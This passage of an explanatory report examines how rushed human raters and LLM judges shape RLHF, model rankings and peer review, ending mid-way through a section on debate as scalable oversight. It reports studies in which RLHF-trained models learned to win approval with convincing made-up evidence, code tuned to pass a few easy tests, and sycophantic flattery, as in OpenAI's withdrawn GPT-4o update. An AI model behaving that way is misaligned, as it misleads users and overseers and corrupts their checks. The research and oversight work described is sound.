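A hurried rating of an AI answer can influence many later answers, because developers train models to produce what raters prefer, whereas a moderator's hurried decision affects one post. Raters usually have more time than moderators, but often too little to check facts. One rater of Google's Gemini told The Guardian that her time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces part of the report. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google told The Guardian that raters help it measure its systems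 but do not directly affect its models. If so, the deadlines could distort Google's measurements but not its training.

Other companies' contractors describe similar pressure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union co-wrote the report, and not all respondents rate AI answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, which gives a rater a good reason to guess.

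Outsiders can rarely tell how rushed a particular model's raters were. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that RLHF datasets usually leave out the raters' workload, breaks and time on task. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't even report how often raters agreed.

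### From a rater's shortcut to a model's habit

An answer's true quality is how good experts would judge it to be if they had unlimited time. Its human rating is the rating a rater gives it in the time she has. Its predicted rating is the reward model's estimate of the human rating. Training directly raises only the predicted rating.

Suppose people ask a model how long they have to appeal against a parking fine. It gives a plain, correct answer 60% of the time and a confident, wrong one 40% of the time. A hurried rater comparing the two looks up the rule and picks the correct answer in 40% of comparisons. In the other 60%, she picks the confident, wrong one. The wrong answer therefore gets a higher human rating than the correct one, even though its true quality is lower.

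The reward model then learns to predict her choices. Under the usual formula, a 60% preference becomes a lead of about 0.4 points for the wrong answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, in the idealised case according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

where *r* is the predicted rating and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high ratings. The table gives the share of wrong answers after training, for this rater and for one who looks up the rule more often.

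| Training strength β | Rater looks up the rule 40% of the time | Rater looks up the rule 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% |
| 5 | 84% | 8% |

The raters differ only moderately, but strong training on their ratings gives models opposite habits. The habit reverses at 50%, where the two answers get the same predicted rating and training has no effect.

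A developer can get the same effect without training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating. With the first rater's reward model, this method picks a wrong answer whenever the candidates include one, which happens 87% of the time with four candidates.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Weak training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it have a higher average predicted rating than answers that don't. Under strong training, a few answers with extremely high predicted ratings can outweigh the average.

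The predicted rating can also differ from the human rating. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a trained model may write answers unlike any in those comparisons. It may then find answers that score well but that no rater would like. This kind of failure is fairly easy to notice. In a 2017 case, researchers trained a model to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure, and anyone who looked at a few could see that they were barely readable. But when the human rating itself is wrong, a developer who glances at a few answers may make the same mistake as the raters.

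### Why more ratings may not help

Some bad ratings do little harm because they are random. A contractor who had trained models for several companies admitted to sometimes paying no attention and choosing at random, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. If careful raters would prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time and a fifth of the ratings are random, the better answer still wins 74% of comparisons, so the reward model learns a weaker version of the right preference. Collecting more ratings makes its estimate more precise.

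Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a shortcut that most raters share. If they all favour confident answers when they run out of time, ten times as many ratings will only measure that preference more precisely. Checking whether raters agree won't expose the shortcut either, as with the moderator and auditor who apply the same word rule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about stress, which they hypothesise, without data, could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. The same reasoning applies to haste.

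Some evidence suggests that rater errors are systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added noise, removing them should have changed the results little. The inconsistent raters may have been rushed, but they may also have had no settled opinion.

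Standard checks on a reward model can miss this kind of damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted increasing shares of the preference labels used to train reward models. Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the strength of the reward signal, which suggests that reward models tolerate a fair amount of bad data. But the usual accuracy score, the share of comparisons a reward model gets right, hardly changed.

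### Long, confident and agreeable answers

According to the summary in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), researchers had found by 2023 that three surface features lead people to approve flawed answers: an assertive tone (Hosking and others), length (Kabir and others) and agreement with the user (Sharma and others). In 2023, Singhal and others trained a model using a reward model built from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and the trained model's answers became longer and worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now lists length and confidence among the common sources of error in preference data.

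Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, since the extra text may be useful, but it is a mistake if the rater hasn't read that text. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested whether the time a rater takes indicates how strongly she prefers one answer. In the dataset it used, time was a weak indicator, and adjusting for the texts' length made almost no difference. One possible explanation is that raters skimmed or skipped parts of the longer texts.

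People may also hold these preferences loosely. In another of Wu's experiments, participants compared pairs of unfamiliar texts. Wu secretly swapped some of their recorded choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. They didn't necessarily choose at random, but someone who had found a factual error in one text would probably have objected to seeing it recorded as her choice.

Researchers call excessive agreement with the user "sycophancy". A rater may favour an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because she shares the user's misconception. Sharma and others found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness.

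Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models had picked up this preference. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, a developer using these reward models would be training a model towards error.

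Shapira and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting responses by predicted rating. Picking the best-scoring response from a larger set increased sycophancy on questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. This matches the theory, but the experiment doesn't establish that rater bias was the original cause, because the researchers didn't observe the people who supplied the ratings.

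### An experiment with timed evaluators

A user who already holds a false belief has trouble noticing that a model has confirmed it. Wen and colleagues asked more broadly whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot, even for people whose only job is to find them. They ran about 150 hours of human evaluation on two tasks.

In the first, a small language model answered two-choice questions about a long passage and argued for each answer it chose. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right, with the passage available. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, so at a normal reading speed an evaluator could read about a fifth of one in that time.

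In the second task, another small model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, of which there were 34 on average. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

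The experiment used three rewards. For the passage questions, one reward model was trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and a more general one was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programs, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they built an automatic proxy for the ratings.

They based the proxy on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The proxy gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests, meaning the two that the original model's programs passed most often, even if it failed the other 32. A program that failed either of those two got nothing, even if it passed all the others.

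This crude rule matched the evaluators' judgements fairly well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.49, so two easy tests predicted human approval better than the full set did.

After RLHF, evaluators approved more answers in all three set-ups, although correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers they approved (the miss rate) rose sharply.

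| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

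Wen and colleagues compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the higher miss rates. Evaluators hadn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on passage questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 for those written before).

The errors had changed in ways that made a quick check less useful. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its made-up evidence more convincing. Programs written after RLHF had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. One of these programs passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed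 only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and found that correctness improved and the miss rate rose much less. This suggests that RLHF would have done much less harm if the ratings had been accurate.

### Faults in the training set-up

The study's title says that language models learn to mislead people "via RLHF", and the paper presents its method as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but their retrained model almost always gave the same answer whatever the question, A in some runs and B in others. When they examined the code, they found several faults.

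The most serious problem is that the reward models never received the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could not check quotations or tell which answer was right. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences of leaving out the passage.

The model being trained also had too little information, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. With so little information, a model can learn to sound right but usually can't learn to answer correctly.

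The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, the passage questions with the general reward model. They first ran the original code and reproduced the original pattern, in which predicted ratings rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could handle them, and asked it to reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. This is stronger than a null result, since the model learned to answer correctly more often once it had the full passages and the ability to use them.

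They also ran the newer model and prompts with the passages cut short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as predicted ratings rose, even though the passages were still cut short. This undercuts their claim that the missing text alone caused the original pattern. The older model or its prompts must have contributed.

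Wen's team replied in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the limited information was deliberate and realistic because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article. The team also noted that training software commonly cuts text short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long passages. It still regards the result as unintended because it never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

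The reply is right that real raters can't read everything, but leaving out the passage is a poor way to imitate this. A rater with three minutes can still look up a suspicious quotation, so made-up evidence carries some risk of rejection, but it carried none with these reward models. The reply also calls the work a "model organism", a system built with known flaws so that researchers can study them. Such experiments are useful, but the paper had contrasted itself with studies that use artificial training conditions.

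### How much of the result stands

Even if the critique is right, evaluators with three minutes and a financial incentive approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. The study is good evidence that training can make errors more convincing when the reward depends on how an argument sounds, but poor evidence of how often this happens, or how large the effect is, in a competent laboratory's training.

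The programming result has held up better. Its reward came from running tests, so the missing passages don't affect it, and Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened text explained most of it. The programming study is also the closest of the three to a study of hurried rating, because its proxy copied what evaluators did in limited time, whereas the people whose evaluations trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. But it had only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

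Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors had become harder to spot. If they had become as convincing as in the original experiment, the share of wrong answers that people missed would have risen from about 47% to 70%. But wrong answers would have fallen from 51 in 100 to 28, so people would have approved about 20 wrong answers in 100, down from 24. A model's errors can therefore become more convincing while people approve fewer wrong answers overall, provided that training also makes the model more accurate.

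Neither side disputes that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They disagree about whether ordinary RLHF produces much misleading behaviour. A new human study with the corrected set-up would help to settle that, and would be more useful with stronger models, since both sides used small ones that are now well out of date.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case from a widely used product involves ChatGPT's users rather than hired raters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI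 believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Giving a thumbs-up takes a moment and requires no checking. Users were also rating replies to their own messages, so they had a personal reason to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows faster when the person who writes a prompt also rates the response, because a rater who holds a misconception is more likely to reward a response that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but the ChatGPT case is consistent with it.

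OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness, since the user test, like the training, relied on what people liked at first sight. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The automated evaluations of behaviour also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

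The case is good evidence that rewarding approval can push a model towards agreement, and that a developer can miss this. It is weaker evidence about hidden errors, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not measure whether users had become worse at spotting mistakes. Many people also noticed the flattery quickly, whereas a model that was persuasive about a technical error might have stayed in use for longer.

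OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if user tests looked good. International Business Times reports that by September 2026, contractors were scoring real ChatGPT replies for excessive agreement, among other things. This gives raters a specific fault to look for, though they still need enough time to work out whether the user was right.

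Developers can also subtract a penalty for agreement from the predicted rating. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty applies only when the user is mistaken, so developers must be able to tell when that is the case, and they need software that reliably recognises agreement. Models often agree indirectly, for instance by accepting a false premise without comment, and training against an unreliable detector could teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses.

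## Automated reviewers and the surface features they reward

Developers and conference organisers increasingly use LLM judges in place of people. The judge's prompt contains the item under review, instructions and usually a rubric of criteria. Some judges score one item at a time. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then averaged the results. Other judges choose between two answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) instructed the judge to compare the answers on six criteria, give a short explanation and finish with a verdict of A or B. They also told it to ignore the answers' order and length.

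An LLM judge does not tire, so it treats the last report in a queue the same as the first. Its reviews can still be shallow, for example because it receives too little information. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares several AI systems for reviewing scientific papers. The cheapest system cost about two cents a review because it truncated each paper, and it could not reliably detect errors. Another processed about 19 times as much text and cost 41 cents a review.

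A judge that receives a whole paper may still lack the evidence to check it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. On the astrophysics papers, the only system that always fetched the cited sources caught 47% of the misrepresented citations, and no other system caught more than 27%. On the machine learning papers, fetching the sources gave no such advantage, possibly because the models had already learned more of that literature in training.

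How much an automated reviewer checks also depends on what the developer asks and pays for. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37% when given 978 lines of instructions. The longer instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate from 37% to 53% but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, which was already at about 60%. Giving Claude tools to run calculations raised its detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91%. A developer's choices can therefore limit checking, much as a manager does by setting a reviewer's quota.

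LLM judges may also have learned shortcuts from the hurried human ratings used in their training. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) make the related argument in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that AI reviewers learn from old peer reviews, many of whose judgements nobody could verify at the time. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, two small models specialised in reviewing machine learning papers caught fewer than 3% of the errors, even in their own field. Their size may explain much of this, but writing something that resembles a review also takes far less ability than finding an error.

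### Measuring a judge's biases

Researchers test for a bias by taking two answers, one known to be better, changing something that should not affect the verdict, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Judges sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted those changes. The table gives the remaining changes per 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

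| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Giving either answer an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Adding an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

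**Order.** The order of the answers hardly affects the newer LLM judges. The problem persists in "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost about 1/37 as much. Swapping the answers changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts, even though they were prompted to ignore order. Older judges can be much worse. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that four families of open-weight models from 2024 picked a different winner in 55% of pairs after a swap, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

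**Length.** GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the 2026 judges mark them down, so padding now changes the verdict mainly when the better answer is padded. Some of these changes may be justified, because the better answer was better only in clarity and coherence, and padding can remove that advantage. The test is also little evidence of how judges treat long answers whose extra text looks informative. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found that some still strongly favoured wordy answers.

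There is less evidence on formatting. Lukassen and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges, but did not test this themselves. They also cite a 2026 test of Jev, a decision model, whose accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points when the worse answer was more elaborately written. That test covered style in general, and neither result shows whether the newest LLM judges are less easily swayed by headings and bullet points.

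**Tone.** Hurried human raters tend to favour a confident tone. The closest tests of LLM judges concern emotional tone and citations invented to add authority, and the 2026 judges penalised both. They chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. An angry answer to a maths question may also be a worse answer, though. Marking down the invented citations, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded, may likewise be sound judgement, since some were absurd. One credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest. These results show that tone has a large effect on newer judges, but not whether they would favour plain confidence.

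**Favouring their own outputs.** A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To control for this, Yang and colleagues compared answers whose quality scores differed by at most a quarter of a point, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. Across 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Having the judge compare the answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LLMs supplied the quality scores, though human experts agreed with about 80% of the resulting classifications in a sample of hard cases.

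Judges also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same model family than from other judges. Familiarity may explain much of this, because text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and controlling for predictability cut the estimated preference by 61%.

The typical 2026 judge is about as biased overall as GPT-4o. Across all twelve tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran, the median 2026 judge wrongly changed or kept about 10 verdicts in 100, compared with 9 for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2026 judges notice bad reasoning much more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo. One test replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept its correct final result. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed this in 35 cases out of 100, and the 2026 judges in 2 to 10.

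Writers can also manipulate graders by tailoring text to them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviewers' scores could rise without any improvement in the science.

### Ranking models with style held constant

Some leaderboards rank models by how often people or LLM judges prefer their answers. If longer answers win more often, a model can climb by writing more. Style-controlled ranking estimates how much style contributes and removes it. It uses the same formula as a reward model, with extra terms for style:

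P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …))

Here θ is a model's strength. Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each β is the effect of that feature on the verdict. For length, *x* might be the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A regression estimates all the θs and βs together from thousands of comparisons. It can separate strength from style because the same two models are compared on many questions, and the difference in length between their answers varies by question.

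Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are always twice as long, so *x* is 1/3. A 60% win rate means the terms in the inner brackets add up to 0.41. If β for length is 0.9, length accounts for 0.3 of this and strength for 0.11. If the answers were equally long, A would win about 53% of the time.

The method corrects only for the features someone has included, and it doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. If A's answers are longer because of a necessary warning, the correction removes credit that A deserves. It also doesn't correct for false statements that both people and judges accept.

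Other biases can survive the correction. Awuni and colleagues used a similar regression to test whether quality or length explained why judges favoured answers from their own model family. The odds that a judge supported an answer were 1.31 times as high if it came from the same family, and 1.35 times as high after controlling for quality and length. The average advantage of 6.7 percentage points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that already corrects for length. The choice of judge could therefore decide which of two models with similar scores ranks higher.

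### A false error rate in the prompt

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer checks less when its prompt says that errors are rare. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs, each giving nine financial figures for three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups.

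According to the prompt, a lookup took three minutes and an error that reached the client lost ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At 2%, about three quarters of reviews made no lookups, and at 10% and above, every review checked all nine figures.

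Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of which contained an error, but told it that the drafter erred only 3% of the time. The reviewer made no lookup in 29 of the 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in nine of the 12 briefs with errors. When told the true rate of 30%, it made at least one lookup in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figures through.

The reviewer still recognised errors as well as before. Whenever it looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. If the error rate had been 3%, skipping the check would have been the right choice, because the expected loss would have been 18 minutes and a full check took 27. At the true rate, the expected loss was 180 minutes. A human reviewer who underestimated the defect rate and followed the stopping rule would also have skipped the check.

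Adding an instruction to the prompt to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of another 40 reviews run with this instruction, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo tested only one model and wrote the costs into its prompt, so the experiment partly measures how well that model follows instructions. A reviewer not told the costs might check more. When given no error rate in a separate test, the same model checked every line of all 20 drafts. The result still shows a risk in telling an AI reviewer how reliable its source is, since an outdated or overly optimistic figure can lead it to skip checking.

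### Scientific peer review

Peer review shows what happens when AI reviewers are introduced where human reviewers can no longer keep up with submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the machine learning conference ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The AI conference AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size.

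Many reviewers turned to AI on their own. Baumann and colleagues report that a detector from the company Pangram classed 21% of 75,800 reviews as AI-generated at ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. Such figures depend heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers, and one classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated while the other classed 5%. Their figures for reviews involving any AI were closer, at 56% and 66%. The practice has also spread beyond computer science. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 12% of reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* were AI-generated in 2025.

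In a randomised experiment, ICML banned some reviewers from using LLMs and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Pangram's detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. Scores and acceptance rates hardly differed between the two rules, but so many reviewers broke the rules that the experiment can't show how LLM use itself affects decisions.

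Reviews under the looser rule were 5% to 7% longer. The senior researchers who oversee reviewers rated these reviews slightly higher in one of the experiment's two comparisons, and adjusting for length removed about half of that difference. An earlier experiment at the NeurIPS 2022 conference found that evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful.

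### Whether AI reviewers find real errors

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and the weakest system caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure. An AI reviewer checks the text it is given, and deleting those statements didn't make the remaining text wrong. Litvak believes a careful human reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but didn't test human reviewers.

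The best results in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues were similar, with 71% of planted errors detected in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. These rates compare well with the limited evidence on human reviewers. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

Finding errors is less useful if the reviewer also raises many false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Some of these probably concerned real faults in the original papers. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the reviewers on clean copies, and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. Even so, an editor who receives 50 comments on each paper may start skimming them.

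In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and backed by evidence. The AI reviewers also tended to exaggerate minor issues and lose track of material across long papers.

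The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because each could make at most five criticisms per paper and so could leave out its weaker ones, while human reviews contained about nine on average. Still, specialists judged the substance of each point, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI reviews are merely polished.

### Cheap second opinions and shared blind spots

At AAAI, an AI system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at under $1 each. In a survey, 54% of respondents found the reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Respondents chose to take part, and their opinions are weaker evidence than tests with planted errors, but both kinds of evidence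 suggest that AI and human reviewers have different strengths.

AI reviewers are also consistent, which people often are not. When NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2026 judges in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues repeated at least 90% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. But a consistent reviewer also repeats its mistakes. If an AI system reviews every paper and never checks sample sizes, every paper with that fault benefits, rather than the handful that would benefit from one human reviewer's same omission.

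Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nature*-family papers, two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and two human reviewers in 3%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The number of independent judges who would provide as much information as *n* judges with correlation *r* is

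n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Switching to a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all of the confident errors of the decision model Jev, even when they used more computation. Correlation does less damage when the aim is to find as many errors as possible, since only one reviewer needs to catch each error. Litvak's systems together found 22 more errors than the best one alone, but they also produced many comments that somebody has to sort.

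Shared errors matter most when one model writes the work and a similar one reviews it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, 100 of which are defective, and a reviewer model has missed 20% of defects in tests. At that rate, 20 defective reports would get through. But if half of the defects come from a misconception that both models share, and the reviewer misses 90% of those and 20% of the rest, 55 get through. Tests with planted errors may not reveal this, because planted errors may not resemble the ones the writing model makes. Lijo had hoped to compare the two kinds, but the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

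At AAAI, each paper also had at least two human reviewers, and the AI review gave no score or recommendation. A human reviewer with different blind spots could still catch an error that the AI system missed. Replacing those reviewers with two more AI reviewers would save a great deal of work but remove much of that protection.

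## Helping reviewers who cannot check everything: scalable oversight

A human reviewer at AAAI could catch errors that the AI system missed, but only if she had the time and knowledge to follow the paper. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help reviewers like her. They assume that the evaluator is honest and wants to reach the right answer, but can't check the work unaided because it is too long or too specialised. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to reviewing a larger number of items.

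The help usually comes from AI, often from the same model whose work is under review, so the reviewer has to decide how far to trust the help as well as the work.

### Critique, debate and decomposition

An AI critique is a written account of possible flaws. In the insurance office, a model might read a damage report and point out that an invoice charges for a new windscreen although the photographs show the old one intact. The reviewer can then look at one photograph instead of reading the whole file. But the model may be wrong, and the reviewer hears only one side of the argument.

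In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question and reply to each other's arguments. A judge, who may know much less than either model, picks the winner. Developers could use the verdicts as rewards in training, which would give each model a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

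Decomposition splits a task into smaller questions that a person can check one at a time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, split each question into parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People then answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and could also overrule the model's other answers. The model then combined the answers into one. This directs human effort to the doubtful parts, but it relies on the model to divide the question sensibly and to report low confidence where it might be wrong.

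### How an opponent can save attention

Suppose a model writes an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the reviewer has time to check one step. If she picks it at random, she has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. For a 90% chance, she would have to check 900 steps, which takes 45 hours at three minutes each. If an opponent has read the whole argument and points to the faulty step, one check is enough. If the opponent points to a sound step instead, she needs only three minutes to reject the accusation.

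Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, made this precise. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other names a step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its claimed result and the two earlier values it depends on. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most about

log₂(*s*) + 3

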